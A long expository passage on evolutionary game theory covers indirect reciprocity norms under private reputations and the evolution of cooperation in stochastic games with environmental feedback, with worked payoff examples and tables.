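This depends on the game. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) let observers consider the recipient's action as well, because both players now act in each encounter. They tested the resulting 1,048,576 combinations of norm and strategy in prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts, where each player does best by matching the other's action. A group of 1,024 combinations were both highly cooperative and highly stable. All of them pair a strategy under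 which good players discriminate with a "consistent" norm, meaning that when the co-player follows the strategy, observers judge a player good if the player does exactly what the strategy prescribes, and bad otherwise.

Of the leading eight, only L2 and L6 pass this test. Under L1, for example, a good donor should refuse a bad recipient, but observers also approve if the donor helps. All eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma Peña and colleagues considered. In stag hunts, however, unconditional cooperators can invade L1, L3, L4 and L7, the norms under which a good donor can help a bad recipient and keep a good reputation. L6 is unstable in some snowdrift games because two bad players who meet both defect, and a mutant who cooperates there can earn more. When errors of judgement are very rare and there are no errors of action, only L2 is stable in all three types of game. Both analyses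 assume that everyone agrees on who is good.

### How one misreading spreads

In models with public reputations, everyone agrees on each player's reputation because one observer judges each interaction and the whole population adopts the verdict. If the observer is wrong, everyone is wrong in the same way, so a donor who acts on the mistaken verdict still appears justified.

With private reputations, each player keeps their own record of who is good and who is bad. Suppose all players consider one another good, except that Ann has misread one of Ben's actions and thinks he is bad. When she refuses to help Ben, she still considers herself good because she thinks she refused a bad player, but everyone else saw her refuse a good one and now considers her bad. Dora then refuses to help Ann. The others approve, but Ann thinks the refusal was unjustified and marks Dora as bad. Ann's one misreading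 has led her to disagree with the others about Ben, Dora and herself.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) worked out where this process ends if no further errors occur. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, the population always returns to a state in which everyone is considered good. Under the other four norms, it may split permanently into two camps whose members consider their own camp good and the other bad. Recovery can be slow. Under L2, the time it takes grows somewhat faster than the size of the population, which gives new errors time to accumulate.

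They then simulated populations in which errors kept occurring. Each player observed 90% of the interactions between others and misread 5% of the actions they saw. In the first simulations, a third of the players followed one of the leading eight, a third were ALLC and a third ALLD, and nobody changed strategy. The first two columns of results below show how often the leading-eight players considered others good. For the last column, Hilbe and colleagues let a population of 50 evolve by imitation and rare mutation among the same three strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1.

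| Norm | Share of own kind considered good | Share of ALLD considered good | Share of time the norm's strategy prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7 (Staying) | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8 (Judging) | 0% | 0% | 50% |

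L3 to L6 fail because a bad donor can become good by refusing to help another bad player. Defectors do this whenever they meet each other, so the more of them there are, the better their reputations. Under L8, everyone ends up bad and nobody helps. Its followers therefore behave just like defectors, and the population spends equal time on each strategy.

Stern Judging fares worst, although it is one of the two norms that did well in Peña and colleagues' analysis. Under this norm, observers approve of donors who help recipients the observers consider good or refuse those they consider bad. If observers' opinions of the recipient are unrelated to the donor's, and good and bad opinions are equally likely, every action has an even chance of approval and reputations carry no information.

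Consistent Standing is similarly strict because only one action in each situation earns a good reputation. It survives better because two players with bad reputations who meet can both redeem themselves by helping. But players who followed it considered only 57% of their fellow followers good, and average cooperation rarely exceeded 65% when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of observing. L1 and L7 also allowed some cooperation, while the other five norms produced almost none.

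Even the result for L2 may be too favourable. Simulated players could choose only between the norm's strategy, ALLC and ALLD. At benefits between 1.5 and 5, where L2 resists both ALLC and ALLD, a mutant that differs from L2 in a single judgement can invade. Cooperation rose with more frequent mutation and peaked when 1% to 10% of strategy changes were random, because L1 or L7 players then coexisted with unconditional cooperators.

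### Forgiveness, scores and gossip

Generosity repairs the damage from mistakes in direct reciprocity, but Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) found in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that it doesn't do so when added to the leading eight. If observers sometimes privately judged a bad action as good, cooperation fell under every norm, because each such judgment created another disagreement. If donors sometimes helped recipients they considered bad, cooperation could rise slightly, since everyone could see the help, but the leading eight still failed to evolve.

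Graded reputations make cooperation more robust to errors. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels good and bad with a numerical score. Observers raise or lower a player's score after each action, and treat the player as good if the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 3 and Ben's score is 5, a misreading by Ann lowers her score for him only to 4. She still helps him, so the others have no reason to judge her differently. With such scores, four of the leading eight evolved and sustained high cooperation even when errors were common. Schmid and colleagues explain the difference between the norms by how easily bad players can gain a good reputation, which is too easy under L3 to L6 in the table above.

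*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* models reputations and amounts of help that vary continuously. In this model, cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio if observers hardly react to new behaviour. Missing some interactions mainly slows the approach to a stable state, whereas under image scoring a low q removes the incentive to help.

Another approach is to reduce disagreement between observers. A public institution can announce one verdict for everyone, and gossip can have a similar effect without a central authority. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) models gossip explicitly. A simple calculation shows the effect of partial agreement in a population of discriminators under Stern Judging, with 2% errors of both kinds as before. If donors and observers form their opinions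 of the recipient independently, 50% of opinions are favourable. If they share an opinion in half of all cases, the figure is 83%, and if they always share it, 96%. Gossip therefore needn't produce complete consensus to restore most of the cooperation. But Michel-Mata and colleagues point out that gossip depends on honest communication, and an institution depends on people trusting it.

Players can also use simpler moral judgements. In Generous Scoring, a strategy from Schmid's thesis, players consider only the donor's last action, as in image scoring, but forgive a refusal with some probability. It is a counterexample to the claim in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) that the leading eight are the minimum complexity that robust indirect reciprocity needs in classical models. If everyone sees every action and players are very patient, the limit on forgiveness is 1 − c/b, the same as for generous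 TFT. At this limit, helping and refusing again give the same payoff, so a discriminator loses nothing by refusing a defector. Schmid proves that Generous Scoring is a Nash equilibrium against any alternative, however sophisticated, but at exactly this limit it offers no protection against neutral drift.

Her model also lets players choose whether to rely on reputation or their own experience. Players with successful strategies use information about other players' interactions only if it is reliable enough. Otherwise, they respond only to how a co-player has treated them.

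### Look twice, forgive once

Michel-Mata and colleagues found a fix that requires neither communication nor numerical scores. An observer looks at several of a donor's actions, judges each one by the norm, and considers the donor good if enough of those actions were good. In the simplest version, "look twice, forgive once", one good action out of two is enough.

Under image scoring, a single observation left only 34% of discriminators in good standing. If observers see two actions and judge a player bad only when both look bad, the same calculation puts 99.8% in good standing. If they require both actions to look good, almost nobody is in good standing. The improvement therefore comes from combining more observations with tolerance, because a strict observer who sees more actions is also more likely to see a mistake.

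With b/c = 5 and 2% errors, "look twice, forgive once" was stable against ALLC and ALLD under all four norms that Michel-Mata and colleagues tested. The norms were image scoring, Stern Judging, Simple Standing (any action towards a bad recipient is good) and shunning (any such action is bad). Intended cooperation exceeded 99.8% under each norm, and actual cooperation was slightly under 98% because 2% of intended help fails. These rates are far above those for the leading eight in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, but those simulations used a higher error rate and a small population, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. A fairer baseline is Michel-Mata and colleagues' own model with one observation and private Stern Judging, in which defectors take over completely.

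The high rates apply to populations that have already reached the cooperative equilibrium. Under private Stern Judging, a few tolerant discriminators can't invade a population of defectors, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. Cooperation was also less reliable when errors, benefits and the number of observations varied. Under Stern Judging, it was below 90% at only 5 of 76 equilibria, but at one of those it was as low as 30%. Players who ignore reputations and almost always help can also invade a population that uses only this rule, because observers forgive their occasional refusals. Adding some stricter discriminators keeps such players out.

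When players could choose how many actions to observe, they did not evolve to use all the information, although it was free. If half of the observed actions had to be good for a player to earn a good reputation, and errors were not too frequent, players who observed two actions outcompeted those who observed four, six, eight or ten. Better-informed observers judge more accurately and so cooperate more with each other. But they also give good reputations to less-informed players, who can then occasionally refuse help without penalty, so the better-informed players can lose despite their more accurate judgements.

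Players don't need to share a norm for this repair to work. Michel-Mata and colleagues mixed players who used image scoring with players who used Stern Judging, and intended cooperation still exceeded 97.5% where discriminators prevailed. Both groups approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one, and a tolerant second look resolves many of the cases where they differ.

### Reputation in a changing environment

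All these models keep b and c fixed. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets payoffs depend on the quality of a shared environment, E, which ranges from 0 (scarce) to 1 (rich). Helping gives a donor (2E − 1)c less than refusing. At E = 1 this is the ordinary donation game. At E = 0.5 both choices give the donor the same payoff, and below that helping gives more, as when fish are so scarce that fishers must hold back to survive. The environment improves whenever the share of donors who help exceeds 1/(1 + θ), where θ measures how strongly cooperation restores it. At θ = 3 this threshold is 25%.

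If the environment is fixed and rich, discriminators can spread among defectors only if there are enough of them. With 2% errors the required share is

(c/b) × (2E − 1)/0.94.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this barrier is 35% at E = 1, 18% at E = 0.75 and zero at E = 0.5. Feedback removes the barrier because defectors degrade the environment until even a few discriminators can spread. By the time discriminators have restored the environment, they are usually too numerous for defectors to return. In Jiang and colleagues' calculations with b = 3 and θ = 3, discriminators took over from every starting mix under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and shunning, but defectors could still win under image scoring. When the benefit barely exceeded the cost, defectors and discriminators could replace each other in endless cycles.

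The result depends heavily on the assumption that cooperating gives an individual a higher payoff than defecting when resources are scarce. On the depleted pasture described earlier, defecting still gave the higher payoff within a round, so degradation alone would not bring cooperators back. Players in this model also respond only to reputations, not to the condition of the environment.

Jiang and colleagues also let two groups with different norms compete. Stern Judging displaced image scoring and shunning from every starting point when the environment could change, and usually beat Simple Standing. Members of each group shared one opinion of every player, so people could disagree only with members of the other group. Stern Judging's success depends on this agreement within the group, which is lost when everyone judges alone from a single observation.

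## How cooperation changes when behaviour alters the environment

In a fixed repeated game, a player who defects risks only the co-player's response. If defection also damages the environment, the defector faces a second loss, because both players have less to gain from cooperating until the environment recovers. Hilbe and colleagues studied how much this second loss matters when players know the current state of the environment.

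Hilbe and colleagues' main two-player example is the pasture game with the same cost, c = 1, but smaller benefits of b₁ = 2 in the better state and b₂ = 1.2 in the worse one. As before, only mutual cooperation leads to the better state. Populations evolved by imitation and rare mutation. Players made a mistake in one in 1,000 decisions and did not discount future payoffs. For comparison, Hilbe and colleagues ran the same process with each game fixed permanently.

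Players mostly defected in both fixed games but soon cooperated nearly all the time in the stochastic game. They had the same 16 strategies in all three cases, because last round's actions determine the state in the stochastic game, so knowing the state adds no information. The extra cooperation must therefore come from the changing payoffs. The result was similar for groups of four playing a public goods game in which the multiplication factor was 1.6 after a round of full cooperation and 1.2 otherwise.

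### A defector loses twice

The cooperative populations mostly used WSLS, and a short calculation with b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1 shows why. Two WSLS players are cooperating in the better state when one of them, Ann, defects on purpose and then returns to WSLS.

| Round | State | Ann's action, then the co-player's | Ann earns | She would have earned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | better | DC | 1.8 | 0.8 | +1.0 |
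| 2 | worse | DD | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | worse | CC | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | better | CC | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Ann gains c in round 1. In round 2 she loses b₁ − c, because both players defect. In round 3 they cooperate again, but the environment has not yet recovered, so she loses another b₁ − b₂. For very patient players, defecting doesn't pay if the losses are at least as large as the gain:

(b₁ − c) + (b₁ − b₂) ≥ c, or 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

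With these numbers, the left side is 2.3 and the right side is 2, so WSLS is an equilibrium. In a fixed game, WSLS is an equilibrium only if b ≥ 2c, and neither 1.8 nor 1.3 is high enough. If the environment always stayed in the better state, Ann would gain 1 by defecting once and lose only 0.8.

A player who always defects against WSLS also does worse than WSLS players do against each other. The defector keeps the environment in the worse state and earns 1.3 every other round, an average of 0.65 per round, while WSLS players earn 0.8. If the better state were permanent, the defector would average 0.9. Because b₁ is greater than b₂, the new condition is always easier to meet than b₁ ≥ 2c, so an environment that defection makes worse can support more cooperation than one that always stays in the better state.

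Hilbe and colleagues proved that when the condition holds, no other strategy, however complicated, does better against WSLS. With discounting, the second loss arrives two rounds after the gain, and the condition becomes δ(b₁ − c) + δ²(b₁ − b₂) ≥ c. In the example, δ must be at least 0.825, which means the game must last at least 5.7 rounds on average.

The contrast with fixed games applies to long games with mistakes. When Hilbe and colleagues varied δ, the probability of another round, in their main example, they found substantial cooperation in all three games for values between 0.9 and 0.99. GRIM was the most common strategy in this range because most games ended before anyone made a mistake. In longer games, only the stochastic game remained cooperative.

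The stochastic game's advantage also depends on the size of the benefit. With b₂ = 1.2, the advantage was largest when b₁ was between 1.5 and 2.5. At lower values of b₁, even the double loss was too small to deter defectors, and at higher values players cooperated in the better game anyway. Geng and colleagues study Q-learners instead of imitators in the same two-state setting.

### Which transitions help

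The calculation extends to other transition rules. Let q₂ be the probability that the better state follows mutual cooperation, q₁ the probability that it follows a round with one cooperator, and q₀ the probability that it follows mutual defection. Suppose for now that these don't depend on the present state. The expected benefit in the next round is then

B₂ = q₂b₁ + (1 − q₂)b₂ after mutual cooperation, and

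B₀ = q₀b₁ + (1 − q₀)b₂ after mutual defection.

A WSLS player who defects once gains c, then loses B₂ − c, then B₂ − B₀. WSLS is therefore stable if 2B₂ − B₀ ≥ 2c, which Hilbe and colleagues write as

(2q₂ − q₀)b₁ + (1 − 2q₂ + q₀)b₂ ≥ 2c.

The probability q₁ doesn't appear. After one player defects, both WSLS players defect in the next round and earn 0, whatever the state. The state affects their payoffs only when they return to cooperation, and by then it depends on the transition after mutual defection.

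If every probability is 0 or 1, there are eight possible games, which fall into four pairs because q₁ does not affect the condition. The last column uses b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1, for which WSLS needs a value of at least 2.

| State after mutual cooperation | State after mutual defection | Left side of the condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | worse | 2b₁ − b₂ | 2.3 |
| better | better | b₁ | 1.8 |
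| worse | worse | b₂ | 1.3 |
| worse | better | 2b₂ − b₁ | 0.8 |

Only the two games in the first row qualify. Hilbe and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated all eight games with b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.2. Players spent most of their time in the better state in six of the games, but they cooperated in only two of those six. In the other four, mutual defection leads to the better state, so defectors can stay there indefinitely while earning nothing. The number of games in which cooperation evolves depends on the payoffs. As b₁ approached 3, cooperation also evolved in the two games where the better state follows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because the better game's payoffs could then sustain cooperation without changes in the environment.

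The link between behaviour and environment can also be probabilistic. In the example, if mutual cooperation always leads to the better state, WSLS remains stable as long as the environment recovers after mutual defection at most 60% of the time. If mutual defection always leads to the worse state, mutual cooperation must lead to the better one at least 70% of the time for WSLS to remain stable.

Cooperation can become impossible even for very patient players if the environment changes in a way that rewards defection. Hilbe and colleagues give an example in which the first player to defect while the other cooperates receives b in every later round, and the other loses c, whatever either of them does. Both players want to defect first, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore doesn't hold for every stochastic game. A similar theorem holds when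 players can always get from any state to any other, but in this example they can't reverse the first defector's advantage.

### How quickly damage should follow

Hilbe and colleagues next asked whether the environment should deteriorate at the first defection or only after many. Groups of four played a public goods game with c = 1, and the multiplication factor depended on how many members had cooperated in the previous round. At a factor of 1, contributions create no surplus.

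| Damage | Factor after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 cooperators | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
| None | 1.6 throughout | 15% | 0.09 |

The groups with the most fragile resource earned the most, and those whose resource never deteriorated earned the least.

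In a group, WSLS players cooperate if everyone did the same in the last round. If one of them defects once while the factor is 1.6, the defector saves the cost of 1 but gives up a return of 0.4, for a gain of 0.6. The defector then loses 0.6 in the round of mutual defection that follows. Without damage, the gain and loss cancel out, so nothing deters the defector. In the other three scenarios, mutual defection reduces the factor to 1, so the defector loses another 0.6 when the group resumes cooperation.

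This second loss is the same whether damage is immediate, gradual or delayed, but the timing matters in groups that keep cooperating despite a defector. A lone defector among three unconditional cooperators earns 0.75 per round if damage is immediate, about 1.09 if it is gradual and 1.2 if it is delayed.

The ranking was the same in a two-player game in which the environment took several rounds of mutual defection to reach its worst state. With a benefit of 1.8 in the best state and 1.4 in the worst, players cooperated 62.8% of the time with immediate damage, 57.0% with gradual damage, 52.6% with delayed damage and 45.3% with none. The differences were smaller here, partly because the worst state was less bad. When players cared only about the present round, cooperation did not evolve in any of the four versions.

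### Slow recovery, broken relationships and time-outs

Suppose the environment recovers more slowly, with mutual cooperation in the worse state restoring the better one only with probability q. The transition vector is then (1, 0, 0; q, 0, 0). Last round's actions no longer reveal the state, so it can matter whether players see it. With b₁ = 1.9 and b₂ = 1.4, Hilbe and colleagues found that payoffs were highest at intermediate values of q.

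A defector loses more when the environment recovers slowly. After a single defection, WSLS players need an average of 1/q rounds of cooperation to restore the environment, so the defector gains 1 and loses 0.9 + 0.5/q, which is 1.4 at q = 1 and 3.4 at q = 0.2.

Slow recovery of the environment also lowers the payoff of a mutant that cooperates once to restore the environment and then exploits the co-player. Against WSLS, this mutant repeats a three-round cycle. It earns 0.4 from mutual cooperation in the worse state, then 1.9 from exploiting the co-player if the environment has recovered or 1.4 if it has not, and then 0 from mutual defection. Its average payoff per round is 0.77 at q = 1 and 0.63 at q = 0.2, while WSLS players can earn 0.9 from each other.

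Mistakes trigger the same slow recovery as deliberate defections. At q = 0 the first mistake is irreversible, leaving the players in a fixed game where b = 1.4 is too low for WSLS. In the simulations, an average of 24 mutants appeared before one took over a WSLS population at q = 0, compared with about 930 at q = 1.

The same trade-off arises when defection can end the relationship. Suppose two players with b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.999 stop interacting with probability q after any round in which someone defected. A player who defects against an unconditional cooperator gains an extra 1 per round, but risks losing future payoffs of about 1,000. Unconditional cooperators can therefore resist defectors once q exceeds about 0.001.

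Cooperation rises with q, but payoffs are highest when q is small and positive. When q is zero, GRIM is the most successful strategy, but a GRIM population earns only a third of the maximum payoff because its members stop cooperating after one mistake. When q is 1, even a population of unconditional cooperators earns only about a third of the maximum, because every mistake ends a relationship.

A time-out is a milder version. Any defection suspends the game, nobody earns anything during the suspension, and play resumes with probability q in each round. A defector who meets an unconditional cooperator earns b once and then nothing for an average of 1/q rounds. This averages bq/(1 + q) per round, compared with b − c for two cooperators, so defecting doesn't pay if

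q ≤ (b − c)/c.

With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the suspension must last at least two rounds on average. Hilbe and colleagues showed that unconditional cooperation can then be a stable end point of evolution, at least when strategies change in small steps. But populations that start with too little cooperation still end up defecting.

Unlike in a fixed game, unconditional cooperators can manage without retaliation when behaviour alters the environment, because a defector loses the chance to exploit them again. This works because the loss falls on the pair in which the defection happened.

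### When everyone shares the same environment

Damage to a fishery or the atmosphere harms everyone, including people who did nothing to cause it. Models of such shared environments usually let the environment change continuously. *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* (2023) distinguishes these eco-evolutionary games, which consist of differential equations, from stochastic games, in which players move between separate games.

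The best-known example comes from Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. Individuals in a very large population either always cooperate or always defect, without responding to the past or to the environment. Let x be the share of cooperators and E the quality of the environment, from 0 to 1. The two change at the rates

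x: x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff)

E: vE(1 − E) × [(1 + θ)x − 1].

The first expression means that the strategy with the higher current payoff spreads. The second means that the environment improves when the share of cooperators exceeds 1/(1 + θ), as in Jiang and colleagues' model of reputation. The parameter v sets how fast the environment changes.

If the game is a donation game at every E, defectors earn c more than cooperators, because any change in the benefit affects both types equally. The first rate is then −cx(1 − x), which doesn't depend on E. With c = 1, a population that starts with 50% cooperators has fewer than 1% after five units of time. Hilbe and colleagues proved that this holds for any shared environment and any payoffs, provided that defectors earn more than cooperators in every state. Feedback alone can't sustain cooperation in these models, because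 environmental damage never hurts defectors more than cooperators.

The outcome changes if cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting once the environment is depleted. Defectors spread while the environment is rich, and they degrade it. Cooperators then spread, the environment recovers, and defectors return. Weitz and colleagues call this cycle an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

Whether a real resource behaves this way depends on its economics. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) point out in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* that the relative reward of intensive harvesting in fisheries depends on the current stock. Cycles are plausible if intensive fishing becomes unprofitable when fish are scarce, but not if fishers still gain by racing to catch the last ones.

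Cycles also require the environment to lag behind behaviour. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, assume instead that the environment adjusts at once to the share of cooperators, and that the payoffs of cooperating and defecting are completely reversed when nobody cooperates. In a donation game, the advantage of defecting is then (2x − 1)c, where x is the share of cooperators and c is the cost of cooperating. Cooperators spread when they make up less than half the population and decline when they make up more, so their share settles at half. It can't overshoot because the environment doesn't lag behind.

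In this model, the half-and-half outcome holds for prisoner's dilemmas in general, from any mixed starting point. In stag hunts, the final level of cooperation depends on how many players cooperate at the start. When Chen and colleagues placed the players on a grid, where each interacted with four neighbours, one of their prisoner's dilemmas settled at about 35% cooperation.

Network structure can remove cycles too. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) gives each pair of neighbours its own environment, which is either rich or depleted. Defecting is the better choice in a rich environment, and cooperating is better in a depleted one. If everyone interacts with everyone, the level of cooperation can oscillate for ever, or the population can end in full cooperation or full defection depending on where it starts. On networks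 where individuals have few neighbours, cooperation can settle at a stable intermediate level.

### Changing games on networks

If each pair has its own environment, unconditional cooperators can benefit from feedback between behaviour and the environment even when defecting gives a higher payoff in every state. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) calculates the size of this benefit in a model where every individual has k neighbours and plays a separate donation game with each. Occasionally a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring. Neighbours with higher payoffs have a slight advantage.

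When the game is fixed, a well-known rule for large networks of this kind is that selection favours cooperation if b/c > k. "Favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. This condition is hard to meet because people have many contacts. Su and colleagues mention a French high school where students had 36 contacts on average, so the benefit would have to be more than 36 times the cost.

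They then let each pair play the better game after mutual cooperation and the worse one otherwise. The condition becomes

b₁/c > k − k′, where k′ = (k − 1)/2 × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

The term k′ is how much the changing game lowers the threshold. If b₁ exceeds b₂ by the cost of cooperating, the threshold falls from 36 to 18.5 in a network with the high school's average number of neighbours, and from 100 to 50.5 in one where everyone has 100 neighbours.

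Such a small difference between the games has a large effect because a higher benefit does little for cooperators on a well-connected network, where defectors receive much of it. For k = 100, the condition is roughly

0.02b₁ + (b₁ − b₂) > 2.02c.

Raising both benefits by 1 adds only 0.02 to the left side, while raising the difference between them by 1 adds 1. The difference helps cooperators directly, since they earn b₁ − c from each other while a defector who exploits a cooperator earns b₂. If the difference is at least 2c, selection favours cooperation for any number of neighbours. Su and colleagues derived these results for weak selection, and the results don't imply that a population will cooperate most of the time.

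The transitions that matter also differ from those in the two-player stochastic game. With 100 neighbours and a difference of c between the games, the threshold is 50.5 if one-sided defection leads to the worse game and mutual cooperation to the better one. It is 100 if both lead to the better game, and 150.5 if one-sided defection leads to the better game and mutual cooperation to the worse one. The game that follows mutual defection has almost no effect. For WSLS players, the game after mutual defection mattered and the game after one-sided defection was irrelevant. WSLS players respond to a defection by defecting, whereas unconditional cooperators go on cooperating, so a defector's next payoff against them depends directly on the game that one-sided defection leads to.

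A changing environment doesn't help cooperation in every kind of game. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, extended the analysis to networks of any shape. They used a different criterion, which is whether a single cooperator is more likely to take over than it would be by chance. In donation games, a changing environment helped, lowering the critical ratio b₁/c from 9.92 to 6.84 on one simulated network where a few individuals had very many neighbours. In two-player public goods games and snowdrift games, it raised the critical ratio.

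The table gives the critical ratios for two very large artificial networks when b₁ exceeds b₂ by c. A ceiling fan is a hub whose neighbours are also linked in pairs, and conjoined stars are two linked hubs, each with its own followers.

| Network | Game | Fixed game | Changing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling fan | Donation | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Ceiling fan | Snowdrift | 1.13 | 1.52 |
| Conjoined stars | Donation | 2.5 | 1.92 |
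| Conjoined stars | Snowdrift | 0.89 | 1.07 |

Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast between donation and snowdrift games on real social networks, including those of grooming macaques and karate club members.

The difference comes from the payoffs of a lone cooperator. In the donation game, a player who cooperates with a defector earns −c in either state, so only the defector loses when the environment deteriorates. In the snowdrift game, both players get the full benefit even if only one cooperates. When the environment deteriorates, the lone cooperator's payoff falls from b₁ − c to b₂ − c, and the defector loses the same amount. In the two-player public goods game, each loses half that amount. New cooperators mostly meet defectors, so this loss affects them more than most players.

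The same reasoning explains why cooperation became harder when mutual cooperation lowered the cost of cooperating instead of raising its benefit. Only lone cooperators then faced the higher cost.

The result for snowdrift games depends partly on the criterion. When Zhang and colleagues used Su and colleagues' criterion, which compares a single cooperator's chance of taking over with a single defector's, the changing environment made no difference on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The equal losses of the lone cooperator and the defector cancel out in that comparison.

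The result for public goods games also seems to contradict Hilbe and colleagues, who found that feedback greatly increased cooperation in groups of four. Their players, unlike those in Zhang and colleagues' model, responded to what others had done. When one member of a group playing WSLS defects, the others stop cooperating, so they don't keep contributing to a resource that the defector has damaged. Zhang and colleagues' cooperators keep contributing, and the defector shares in the proceeds.

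## Cooperation with and without knowledge of the environment's state

In the stochastic games of Hilbe and colleagues, players always know the state of the environment. People who share a resource often don't know its state, because resources such as fish stocks and groundwater are hard to measure. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, therefore analysed each game twice, once with players who know the state and once with players who don't. When payoffs substantially influenced who copied whom, state information usually raised cooperation or made no difference, but in some games players cooperated more without it.

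### One game, two sets of strategies

The model has two players, two states and the same payoff structure as the pasture game, with c = 1. Players don't discount the future, and each intended action fails with probability 0.01.

Informed players choose among the 256 deterministic memory-one strategies, and uninformed players among the 16 that ignore the state. Informed players can also use these 16, so information only adds strategies. If it lowers cooperation, the added strategies must change which ones survive.

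Payoffs come from a Markov chain like the one for fixed games, but with eight outcomes instead of four, because each of CC, CD, DC and DD can occur in either state. The probability of moving from one outcome to another is the chance that the environment enters the new state, multiplied by each player's chance of taking their new action there.

Suppose two WSLS players have just cooperated in the worse state, and mutual cooperation restores the better state with probability 0.2. Both intend to cooperate again, and each does so with probability 0.99. Both cooperate in the better state with probability 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.196, and in the worse state with probability 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.784. In the remaining 2% of cases, at least one of them defects by mistake.

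The long-run frequencies of the eight outcomes then give a player's average payoff:

b₁ × (how often the co-player cooperates in the better state) + b₂ × (how often the co-player cooperates in the worse state) − c × (how often the player cooperates).

Strategies spread by imitation and rare mutation in a population of 100. Kleshnina and colleagues define the value of information, V, as the population's long-run cooperation rate with state information minus its rate without it. If V is −0.05, informed players cooperate five percentage points less often than uninformed ones, and the game has a benefit of ignorance.

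### A time-out that ends by itself

In the automatic-return game, any defection in the better state leads to the worse state. After one round there, the players return to the better state whatever they did. The transition vector is (1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 1). The worse state is a kind of time-out, but unlike in the time-outs described earlier, players can still earn something during it. Kleshnina and colleagues used b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.3.

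Uninformed players can't sustain cooperation with WSLS here. If one of two WSLS players defects, both defect in the next round, during the time-out. By the time they cooperate again, the environment has recovered. The defector gains c = 1 and loses only b₁ − c = 0.8. Cooperation would require b₁ ≥ 2c, just as it would if the better state were permanent.

Informed players can use a better rule. In the better state, they cooperate only after mutual cooperation. In the worse state, they cooperate after mutual defection but defect after a round in which only one player cooperated. The table shows what happens if Ann's co-player follows this rule and Ann defects once before following it too.

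| Round | State | Ann's action, then the co-player's | Ann earns | She would have earned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | better | DC | 1.8 | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| 2 | worse | DD | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | better | DD | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | worse | CC | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 5 | better | CC | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Ann gains 1 and loses 2.1. In round 3 the environment has recovered, but the players defect once more. This brings back the worse state, where they resume cooperation. Ann therefore suffers a loss from the poor environment that she would have avoided under WSLS.

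Ann has a stronger temptation to defect in round 4, when both players are supposed to cooperate in the worse state. Defecting there would earn her 1.3 instead of 0.3. She would then earn 0 instead of 0.8 in the next round, and 0.3 instead of 0.8 in the one after that. The gain of 1 is smaller than the loss of 1.3, but only just. In general, very patient players have no reason to defect at this point if

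2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

Kleshnina and colleagues proved that the rule is a subgame perfect equilibrium under this condition. With their payoffs, the left side is 2.3 and the right side is 2.

An uninformed player with one round of memory can't follow the rule, which prescribes different responses to mutual defection in the two states. Uninformed players who always cooperate after mutual defection are playing WSLS, which a defector can exploit. If they never do, they are playing GRIM and can't recover from a mistake. In the simulations, informed populations consistently learned to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defected. Information helped cooperation at every benefit b₁ and selection strength that Kleshnina and colleagues tried.

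### A time-out that someone has to end

The conditional-return game differs in one entry, giving the vector (1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0). Players in the worse state now return to the better state only if at least one of them cooperates.

This small change makes WSLS work without state information. After a slip, both WSLS players defect in the worse state and the environment doesn't recover, so they resume cooperation there without needing to know which state they are in. A deliberate defector suffers both losses, as on the pasture, and WSLS is stable if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

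The difference is clear from what various uninformed players earn per round against WSLS if mistakes are very rare.

| Player facing WSLS | Automatic return | Conditional return |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Risker | 0.87 | 0.70 |
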